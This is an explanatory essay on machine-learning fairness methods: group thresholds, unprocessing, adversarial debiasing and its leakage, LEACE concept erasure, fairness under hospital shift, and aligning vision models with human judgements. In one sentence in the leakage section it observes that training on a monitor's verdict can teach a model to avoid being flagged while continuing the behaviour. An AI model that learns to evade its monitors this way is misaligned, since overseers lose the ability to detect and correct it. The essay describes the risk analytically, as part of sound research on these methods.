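For yes/no decisions based on tabular data, the same balance can usually be reached after training. *Post-processing* changes a trained model's outputs, or the thresholds that turn its scores into decisions, without changing its parameters. In a comparison of 11,000 models, adjusting the thresholds of a single accurate model gave results at least as good as every training method tested. None of those methods used an adversary, but a smaller study has since tested one that does.

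### Thresholds for two groups

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) worked out how to choose a separate threshold for each group so that the groups' error rates match. Suppose a lender has two groups of 225 applicants each, and a model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. In both groups, 100 people would repay and 125 would default, but the model separates repayers from defaulters better in group A.

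| Estimated chance of repaying | Group A: would repay / would default | Group B: would repay / would default |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 / 20 | 60 / 15 |
| 40% | 10 / 15 | 20 / 30 |
| 10% in group A, 20% in group B | 10 / 90 | 20 / 80 |

The lender makes the fewest mistakes with a 50% threshold for everyone, but then approves 80 of the repayers in group A and only 60 in group B. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender can lower group B's threshold to 30%. It then approves 20 more repayers and 30 more defaulters, a net increase of ten mistakes.

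Equalized odds also requires the same approval rate among defaulters. No pair of fixed thresholds achieves this here, except by approving everyone or no one, so the lender has to make some decisions at random. The best solution keeps group B's threshold at 50% and approves each group A applicant in the top row with 75% probability.

| Rule | Repayers approved (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) | Total mistakes |
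|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80, 60 | 20, 15 | 95 |
| Equal opportunity | 80, 80 | 20, 45 | 105 |
| Equalized odds | 60, 60 | 15, 15 | 110 |

Under equalized odds, 25 people in group A lose loans and nobody in group B gains one. Hardt and colleagues say that a classifier satisfying equalized odds has to treat everyone as poorly as the group hardest to classify. In their study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, a lender could keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity across racial groups, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

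Thresholds can be enough because a perfect score already contains everything the inputs reveal about the outcome. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is 40%, also knowing their job or address doesn't improve the prediction. A rule that uses only the score and the group can therefore reproduce the error rates of any rule that uses all the inputs. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect score gives a nearly optimal result.

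### Unprocessing

Many later papers reported beating this method. Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that two common errors made those comparisons unreliable.

One error was to compare methods that left different gaps in error rates. Researchers usually set post-processing to remove the gap completely, while most training methods leave some. Suppose a new method has 80% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, and post-processing has 78% accuracy and no gap. The new method looks more accurate, but post-processing might also reach 80% if it were allowed the same gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

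The other error was to compare methods built on different base models. A fairness method built on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, may beat a post-processed logistic regression simply because gradient boosting predicts better.

*Unprocessing* corrects for this by taking the scores of a model trained for fairness and choosing the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. Researchers can use the result to judge how good the underlying scores are and compare the model directly with an ordinary one. They can then post-process both models to the same gap.

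Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of model and method, which included four ordinary models and five fairness methods. Two of the fairness methods changed the training data, and three changed the training itself. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, making 1,000 models per task. Five datasets came from a US census survey, and each provided one task with four racial groups and one with two. A sixth dataset, on medical care, added one more task, for a total of 11 tasks and 11,000 models.

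For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the one that was most accurate on held-out data, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for a range of permitted gaps. On new test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every gap, within the margin of error. Choosing the thresholds usually took seconds, while one of the better training methods took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

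On three of the five census tasks with four groups, a fairness method produced the most accurate model. But the model's advantage came from its better scores, and thresholds could turn those scores into any of the trade-offs.

The findings have clear limits:

- All the data was tabular.
- The fairness criterion was equal error rates, or equalized odds.
- The thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.
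- None of the five fairness methods used an adversary.

Some of the tasks were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and house moves had gaps below one percentage point before any correction.

### When thresholds fail

Post-processing can fail badly if the model's scores leave out useful information. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two inputs. As an illustration, suppose half of all applicants repay, and guessing whether an applicant will repay is right 90% of the time from their group and 80% of the time from their credit record. Among applicants with the same outcome, the record is unrelated to the group.

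The most accurate yes/no model uses only the group, so its output gives post-processing no other information. To meet equalized odds, the post-processed model must ignore the group, which makes it right only half the time. A model trained with the fairness requirement would use the credit record, meet equalized odds and be right 80% of the time.

Keeping the model's probabilities solves this version of the problem. In the group that usually repays, applicants with a good record have a 97% chance of repaying, and those with a bad record have a 69% chance. In the other group, the chances are 31% and 3%. Setting the threshold at 80% for the first group and 20% for the second makes every decision follow the record, which recovers the fair model. But Woodworth and colleagues show that if the model is too limited to use both inputs, post-processing can fail even with probabilities.

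Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their data. They suggest that gradient boosting produces nearly ideal scores on tabular data, which would satisfy the condition in Hardt and colleagues' theorem. If so, there is less reason to expect the same result with small datasets or weak models.

Thresholds also work poorly when a team chooses them on unsuitable data. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard threshold tool in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to education. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the original gap in positive predictions was above 20 percentage points, but made it worse in 3 of the 4 where the gap was below 5 points. Each of the five failures with large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data.

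Held-out data matters because a model can memorise its training examples. It then makes no errors on them in any group, so there seems to be no gap to correct. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a decision tree on the Adult census data. A training method that enforced equal opportunity left no gap on the training data but a gap of 8.8 points on new data. Thresholds chosen on held-out data left a gap of 1.1 points, with the same 81% accuracy.

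### The fairness adjuster

Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues compared post-processing directly with an adversary. Their *fairness adjuster*, which Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, describe, moves the second target into a separate stage:

1. Train a base model for accuracy alone, then freeze it.
2. Train a second model, the adjuster, whose output is a correction to the base model's score. Its loss is

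distance between corrected and original predictions + λ × fairness term

An adversary can supply the fairness term. The surprising part is that the second stage never uses the true labels. For squared error, if f is the original prediction, g the correction and y the label,

(f + g − y)² = (f − y)² + g² + 2(f − y)g

The correction can't change the first term, and the last term averages to zero if the base model's errors are unrelated to the corrections. That leaves g², which we can compute without labels. Likewise, in the film example, a correction of 0.2 points added 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected error.

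The adjuster can therefore work with a model bought from another company, and with data that records people's demographics but not their outcomes. Eberhard and colleagues prove that for linear regression with a convex fairness term, the two stages produce the same model as training on both targets at once. For other models, they tested the method with gradient boosting, repeating five-fold cross-validation 50 times. They set λ so that both groups received favourable predictions at about the same rate.

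| Dataset | Accuracy without fairness term | Adversarial debiasing | Fairness adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 70.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Adult | 80.4% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| COMPAS | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

The two methods were almost equally accurate on all three datasets. This fills part of the gap left by Cruz and Hardt, but the evidence is weaker. German Credit covers only 1,000 people and dates from the 1970s, and Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of serious problems with how its data was collected. On Adult, the base model predicted a high income for essentially no women, and its accuracy was well below the 86.0% that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell got from a simple model.

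The fairness criterion also differs. Eberhard and colleagues call it equalized odds, but it requires equal rates of favourable predictions, which is demographic parity. They also didn't compare the adjuster with plain thresholds. The adjuster still trains against an adversary, so it may still be unstable, although a failed run leaves the base model intact.

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues did the same for penalties earlier, in *FRAPPÉ* (2023). They add a correction to a frozen model and train only the correction, using any existing fairness penalty. For linear and logistic regression, they prove that the two-stage objective differs from the joint one only by a constant, so the two approaches give the same trade-off at each value of λ. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the two approaches had similar trade-offs in experiments. The correction depends on a person's details and doesn't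 require knowing their group.

### When training on both targets still makes sense

Ordinary group thresholds can't be used if nobody knows an applicant's group when the decision is made. One solution, used in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), is to train a separate model to predict group membership. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best fair classifier then adjusts each person's threshold according to their probability of belonging to each group. For example, suppose demographic parity calls for thresholds of 60% and 40% in two equally large groups. Someone with a 75% chance of belonging to the second group would face a threshold of 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%.

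This can work very well when the group is easy to infer. Delaney and colleagues trained networks to recognise attributes such as earrings in celebrity photos, and also to predict gender. They then used the gender prediction to adjust the thresholds. The table shows results for attributes that depend on gender, where the gap is the difference in equal opportunity.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
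| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 26.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 points |
| Adjusted thresholds | 85.8% | 3.9 points |

The adversary hardly reduced the gap, so this result may reflect its tuning more than what adversaries can do. Thresholds worked less well for detecting hate speech in tweets. When Delaney and colleagues optimised for accuracy, the gap between men and women fell from 21.4 points to 8.5, still above the 5-point limit they had set on held-out data. Using people's recorded gender instead of a guess did not reliably improve results across their text experiments, which suggests that the main problem was too few examples of hate speech.

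So a missing attribute doesn't make joint training necessary. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) presents one method for use during training and another for use afterwards, neither of which needs the attribute at decision time. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that both methods approach the best possible trade-off with enough data and good enough models. Combining the two generally gave results between those of each method alone.

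The law may be a stronger reason to train on both targets. An insurer that can't set prices by gender can't apply different corrections to men and women, and guessing a customer's gender to do so may be no better. A jointly trained model needs a customer's gender only during training. Delaney and colleagues describe their own method as a form of positive discrimination that may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. But they note that other fairness methods may also be adjusting for group. If so, joint training differs less from a later correction than it appears to.

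The case for joint training is also stronger when the output is text or an image. Thresholds can be applied to a model that takes photos or tweets as input, as long as it outputs a score. A generated bug fix has no score that someone could raise slightly to make the code look more human. Cruz and Hardt left images and text to future work, and Eberhard and colleagues did the same with language models and image generators.

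Post-processing is still possible for such outputs. *FairImagen* (2025) reduces gender and racial bias in images from the generator Stable Diffusion without retraining it. It had the best overall balance of fairness, accuracy and image quality among the post-processing methods compared. The comparison doesn't show whether training the generator on both goals would have worked better.

Finally, thresholds don't help if other people will use the model's representation. Suppose an insurer gives a partner company the list of numbers that its network computes for each customer. Changing the price thresholds doesn't change those numbers, so the partner could still train a classifier to recover gender from them. *FedFACT* (2025), which offers both kinds of method, lists this as a limitation of post-processing. To protect the shared data, the insurer has to change the representation, for example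 by training it against an adversary.

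## Does beating the adversary mean that the second goal is met?

Beating the adversary does not by itself mean that the second goal is met. An adversary that does no better than chance shows only that this adversary can't predict the attribute at this point in training. A new classifier, such as the partner company's, might still predict it. Researchers call the information that such a classifier recovers *leakage*. To measure it, they freeze the trained representation, train a new classifier to predict the attribute from it, and check whether that classifier beats chance on held-out examples.

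### Recovering race from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In separate tasks, they trained networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, with labels taken from its emojis, and whether it mentioned another user. Before training, they deleted the emojis or mentions that would have revealed the answer.

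The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and wording, with African-American English treated as a sign of a Black author and Standard American English as a sign of a white one. Because the labels were partly based on wording, race was unusually easy to predict from the text, which made hiding it a hard test of adversarial training.

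Each network had a task classifier and an adversary, with a gradient reversal layer in front of the adversary. The data was balanced, so random guesses about an attribute would be right 50% of the time. After training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the same tweets. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary.

The adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50% during training. The attacker did better in every case.

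| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, network trained without adversary | Attacker's accuracy, network trained with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

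So the adversary partly succeeded. If leakage is measured as the attacker's accuracy above 50%, the adversary removed 59% of the leakage of race in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. The sentiment figure also overstates the improvement, because on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker identified race 59.7% of the time instead of 56.0%.

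Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising its weight from 1 to as much as 5, and using up to ten adversaries at once. For race in the sentiment task, neither a larger hidden layer nor a higher weight improved on the original adversary. Five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the main task at all. Five adversaries also worked best for gender, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.1%. For age, a weight of 5 worked best. It lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.2% and task accuracy by 5.7 points, but the sentiment network couldn't learn its task at that weight.

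Balanced data is rare in practice, so they repeated the sentiment test with one race more common among the positive tweets and the other among the negative ones. Without an adversary, the attacker identified race 73.5% of the time. The standard adversary reduced this to 60.6%, and five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%. Larger adversaries reduced it less than the standard one did.

### Where the information goes

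The attacker's success is odd, since it had the same architecture and data as the adversary. Attackers that Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested on the training tweets alone still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the network had not fully removed the attribute even from the tweets it was trained on. This is evidence against overfitting, where the network would remove the attribute from the training tweets but not from new ones.

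A more likely explanation is that the representation kept changing while the adversary was learning to read it. The network only has to defeat the current adversary, and it can do that by rearranging the information instead of removing it, just as the pricing model could beat a fixed adversary by reversing its prices. By the time the adversary catches up, the information may have moved again. The attacker's task is easier because the representation has stopped changing. Training the adversary for longer, as Moyer and colleagues suggest, should help, but this isn't guaranteed.

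The same concern applies beyond hidden attributes, such as when the second signal is a monitor's verdict on a model's behaviour. Training on that verdict can teach the model to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour.

The problem has persisted since 2018. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from the activity of their genes. They also trained an adversary to predict each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two updates that trained the network to hide these attributes. Logistic regression could still recover considerable information about the attributes after training. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced the leakage, though not steadily,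 and did not eliminate it.

Logistic regression is much simpler than the multi-layer adversary, so it seems unlikely that the adversary was just too small. Paul and colleagues point out that a correlation between an attribute and the main target can be another obstacle. If one dataset consisted mostly of old mice, for example, any accurate prediction of age would be a clue to which dataset a mouse came from.

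### Why a leaky representation can win

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that adversarial training can also fail when removing the attribute should be easy. In their setup, some numbers in the representation describe only the main task and others describe only the attribute, and each set is enough to predict its target perfectly. Dropping the second set should remove the attribute. But training can instead lead to a representation that still depends on the attribute, because the adversary does equally well on both representations and the one that keeps the attribute separates the main task's labels more clearly.

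In an invented example, a network has to distinguish doctors from nurses using a single score. Each person has a profession number and a gender number, which is 1 for men and −1 for women. The clean score is the profession number alone, and the leaky score adds half the gender number to it.

| Group | Clean score | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|
| Female doctors | 3 | 2.5 |
| Male doctors | 1 | 1.5 |
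| Female nurses | −1 | −1.5 |
| Male nurses | −3 | −2.5 |

If the adversary predicts gender by applying a cutoff to the score, it does equally well in both columns, because the four groups come in the same order. But the gap between the lowest doctors and the highest nurses is 2 for the clean score and 3 for the leaky one, so a classifier that maximizes the gap between the professions will use the leaky score.

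The proof assumes linear models on top of a frozen representation, but Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on a language model without those restrictions. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another without relying on negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. They tested for this reliance by measuring accuracy on cases that break the pattern, such as contradictions without a negation word. Adversarial training reduced the model's reliance on negation, but a substantial amount remained. On two Twitter tasks, adversarial training made no significant difference. When they started from a classifier that didn't rely on negation, adversarial training caused the classifier to start using negation.

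They also criticise leakage as a measure of failure. A representation may contain information that the final classifier ignores. And if 80% of contradictions contain a negation word while 80% of the other sentence pairs don't, then anyone who knows the right answer can guess whether there is a negation word 80% of the time. No adversary can remove that clue without damaging the main task. (Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data avoids this second problem, but not the first.)

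The right measure depends on the purpose. Leakage matters to an insurer that shares its representation, but an insurer that only publishes prices can test the prices directly.

### Erasing an attribute with a formula

One can also remove an attribute with a single calculation instead of training against an adversary. *LEACE* (2023) introduced the standard method of this kind, which guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the attribute. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If women and men have the same average representation, every linear classifier gives them the same average score, and the paper proves that none can then predict gender better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference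 to predict gender.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible:

1. Rescale the representation so that its values are uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and remove all variation along it.
3. Undo the rescaling.

As a formula,

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is one person's representation, μ is the overall average, W does the rescaling, P picks out the direction to remove and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

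For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction. An older method trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. In the LEACE team's test of erasing part-of-speech information from a language model's representation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the older method removed 360 and still hadn't finished. Kumar and colleagues found that the older method could eventually destroy everything useful for the main task.

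LEACE also erased gender from representations of short biographies and used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 15.8 points. Erasure had given women and men the same average representation overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

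### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The two numbers always match for women and always differ for men. Each number averages zero in both groups, so LEACE would change nothing and no linear classifier could detect gender. But a nonlinear classifier could detect it by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

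Real representations have the same weakness. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) applied two other linear methods to word vectors with a male or female bias. Afterwards, a new linear classifier identified the bias with only about 54% to 55% accuracy, but a nonlinear one was 93% to 94% accurate. Their method, which repeatedly removes whatever a small neural network can find, lowered the nonlinear classifier's accuracy to 70%.

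The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open.

Later work has made some progress. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes the attribute gradually, which shows how much usefulness the representation loses along the way. Representations from more capable models lost less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) calls the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods limited and proposes a method with its own guarantees.

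### Patients with the same diagnosis

Linear erasure can also leave a linear clue to the erased attribute among people who share the same main label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this with 19,237 chest X-rays. They imagine a hospital that shares representations of its X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. The hospital has to accept that the diagnosis alone gives some evidence about the tube, so the test is whether the representation reveals more than the diagnosis does.

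Suppose a score averages 1 for X-rays with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. The average is then 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without, because those are the shares of X-rays that show a collapsed lung. Global erasure has to make these averages equal, and the simplest way is to lower the scores of X-rays with a tube by 0.77. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a lower score then suggests a tube, whereas the original score averaged the same with or without one.

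He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear classifiers. If the diagnosis and the attribute are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal of the diagnosis can have equal averages across attribute groups both overall and within each diagnosis. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in much the same way.

On the real X-rays, tubes were still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. A common check would have missed this. An attacker who saw only the representation was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, which seems to suggest that the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. The alternative from He et al. equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. It recovered most of the performance that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed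 within a preset margin of LEACE's. Neither method guarantees protection against nonlinear attackers.

Both guarantees are also exact only for the data used to calculate the erasure. On new data, the averages will differ slightly. The squared difference grows with the size of the representation and shrinks with the number of examples.

### Moving to another hospital

A model's balance between accuracy and fairness can also change when the data changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this across hospitals in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Their 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. Fairness meant missing illness equally often in each group. With ordinary training, the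 rate of missed illness differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. On the Boston data, several methods, including one that used an adversary, could close such gaps with little effect on overall accuracy, although fairer models sometimes gave less reliable probabilities for some groups.

The team then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. The models that were most accurate in Boston tended to be the most accurate elsewhere too, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside data. In another three, the correlation was positive but weak.

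One model was trained on data from Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease, so a false positive meant telling an ill patient that nothing was wrong. On the Stanford data, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston data, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules a hospital could follow to choose a model for use elsewhere, testing them across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. On average, picking the model whose representation leaked the least about the attribute led to smaller gaps on outside data than picking the one with the smallest gap on the hospital's own data. Among the training methods, an adversary with gradient reversal had the smallest average gap on outside data. So an adversary can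 be useful even if it removes an attribute only partly, and leakage can be worth measuring even when nobody plans to share the representation.

This is an average, though, so it doesn't show which model will be fair at a particular hospital. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the adversary's advantage over ordinary training, but 42 overlapping comparisons on five outside datasets can't provide that much independent evidence.

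Paul and colleagues' mouse study found a similar but less consistent benefit. With an adversary, the average error in predicted age varied less across three datasets the network hadn't seen. Increasing the adversary's weight didn't steadily improve the results. Too much weight could make the errors differ more between tissues, probably because the network lost useful biological information.

Accuracy can drop on new data as well, even if the ranking of models stays the same. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a system correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep monitoring a model's performance, overall and for each group, after they start using it.

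## Can a model learn to agree with people or other models without losing accuracy?

A model can learn to agree with people or with another model without losing accuracy, and in several experiments its accuracy rose. Matching a second target can give a model more information, whereas hiding an attribute takes information away. For example, the label "lizard" on a photo leaves out where the lizard is and that lizards have more in common with dogs than with ferns. People know both, so a model may learn something useful by matching their judgements, though it may also learn their mistakes.

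### Matching where people look

Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of an image that people and networks use to recognise objects. The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player picks out parts of a photo and a neural network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The more often players chose a pixel, the more important it was considered. The game covered nearly 200,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories. Players tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools.

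The team measured a pixel's importance to a network by how much a small change in the pixel would change the output. They then calculated the rank correlation between the network's importance map and the human one, and divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% means the network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

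None of the 84 networks tested came close. The highest score for agreement with people was 38%, and networks more accurate than that one tended to score lower. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of images correctly but scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks beat a single average map, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

Fel and colleagues' remedy, the *neural harmonizer*, is a penalty on the difference between the two maps:

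total loss = classification loss + λ × distance between the network's map and the human map

(There is also a standard penalty on large parameters.) The two maps have different scales, so the distance takes a few steps to compute:

1. Blur and shrink both maps to several sizes, so that the network has to match the general region as well as the exact pixels.
2. Rescale each map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
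3. Set all negative values to zero, so that only the important regions count.
4. Add up the distances between the two maps at every size.

Most ImageNet photos have no human map. For those, the network trains on the classification loss alone.

A vision transformer, which unlike older designs has no built-in preference for combining nearby pixels, improved the most. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. Two older networks improved similarly. In a fourth network, agreement rose a lot but accuracy hardly changed.

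The transformer also became more like people in a way that the penalty didn't target. In a separate experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal when only some of its important pixels were visible. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose at about the same rate as people's.

One plausible reason for the gain in accuracy is that networks rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, and a penalty that directs the network to the cow's face discourages this. But some of the gain may have come from the training settings. Fel and colleagues checked that networks trained with the same settings but without the penalty only matched published accuracy, but they describe this check only for the two older networks, not for the transformer.

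### Accuracy, robustness and human vision

A later paper, *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), found the same divergence between accuracy and human vision in images altered to fool a network. The researchers looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify each image, then measured the size of that change and how well it lined up with the regions people find important. A change to a monkey's face is easier for a person to notice than one scattered across the background.

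Across 283 networks, fooling the more accurate ones required larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those changes lined up less with the important regions (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had an average correlation of −0.15 with the human maps, compared with 0.38 for a network that was 79.0% accurate.

The usual defence against images altered to fool a network is to train on such images, but this lowers accuracy. In Linsley and colleagues' comparison, the change needed to fool a network averaged 24.0 after this training and 14.7 after harmonization, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Feng, Linsley and mostly the same colleagues, reports that both methods improve robustness and agreement with people, but only harmonized networks keep their accuracy.

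The divergence also appears outside importance maps. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with people's judgements of distorted images. Larger models, longer training and other changes that usually raise accuracy consistently lowered agreement with people.

Nearly all the networks were trained for accuracy alone, so these trends show what happens to agreement when it isn't a training target. They don't prove that accuracy and agreement conflict. The harmonized networks scored higher on both accuracy and agreement than the same designs trained without the penalty, so the originals were not on the Pareto frontier.

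### Matching what people find similar

People can also supply information about how objects relate. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. The public THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, about photos of 1,854 objects.

A network's representation gives each pair of images a similarity S, and a standard formula turns the three similarities into probabilities:

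probability that a and b are the closest pair = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

Suppose the similarities are 2 for a dog and a fish, 1 for the dog and a sofa, and 0 for the fish and the sofa. The network then gives a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%, that the sofa is the odd one out. If a person chose the sofa, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. Training lowers the loss by moving the dog and the fish closer together, or the sofa further away.

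Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, showed that fitting a model to human judgments can make it much less accurate. They took a trained network and learned a matrix W that transforms its representations to fit people's similarity judgments. They then tested whether the new representations were still useful by training simple classifiers on them with five examples per class. The table gives the results for one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

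| Representation | Agreement with people | Average accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.71% | 67.71% |
| Naive fit to human answers | 60.13% | 47.62% |
| Fit that preserves local structure | 60.05% | 69.91% |

Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible agreement is about 67%. The naive fit succeeded by that measure, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points. Three randomly chosen objects rarely include two breeds of dog, so the human answers are mostly about broad categories, and nothing in the naive loss keeps the breeds apart. After the naive fit, only 12.2% of images had the same nearest neighbour as before.

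The repair was to penalise unnecessary changes to the representation:

loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with people + α × change in local structure + λ × distance of W from a multiple of the identity matrix

A multiple of the identity matrix would stretch the whole representation evenly without changing relative similarities, so the last term favours small rearrangements. The middle term compares each image's closest neighbours before and after the rearrangement. With both terms, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. Accuracy rose above its original level, and agreement was only 0.08 points lower than with the naive fit.

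To check that the human answers mattered, the team repeated the fit with deliberately wrong ones. This either changed nothing or made accuracy much worse. Even with the correct answers, networks trained only on ImageNet improved at recognising broad categories but hardly at all on other tasks, and some CLIP models became slightly less accurate at fine distinctions.

### AligNet

A year later, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, extended the approach to retraining whole networks. (The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according to The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable*.) Photos of 1,854 objects are too few for that, so their method, AligNet, uses a second model to produce more judgements:

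1. Fit a strong image model, the teacher, to the THINGS answers, with a penalty that preserves its local structure. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Use the teacher to sort ImageNet's photos into broad groups, then draw ten million sets of three, each with two photos from one group and one from another.
3. Record the teacher's probability for each possible closest pair.
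4. Retrain other networks to match those probabilities, with a penalty on moving their parameters far from where they started.

To test the results, the team collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. When the three images came from very different categories, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet agreed with the majority 36.1% of the time before AligNet, barely better than guessing, and 67.7% afterward. A typical person agreed with the majority 61.9% of the time. The model can exceed this because it learns the usual answer, while individuals sometimes give an unusual one.

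With a single labelled example per class, the retrained networks were also more accurate than the originals in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. This may be because retraining changed which images the networks represent as similar. The original transformer placed photos of lizards close to photos of plants with similar colours and textures. After retraining, it placed them closer to other animals, so one photo of a lizard became a better example of "animal".

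Part of the gain comes from copying a strong teacher, as in ordinary distillation. Some networks still improved when the team skipped the first step and used a teacher with no human data. The human-adjusted teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, but the average difference was small. But the teacher itself also became better at recognising new subtypes of familiar categories after AligNet training, and it can't have learned that from a stronger model.

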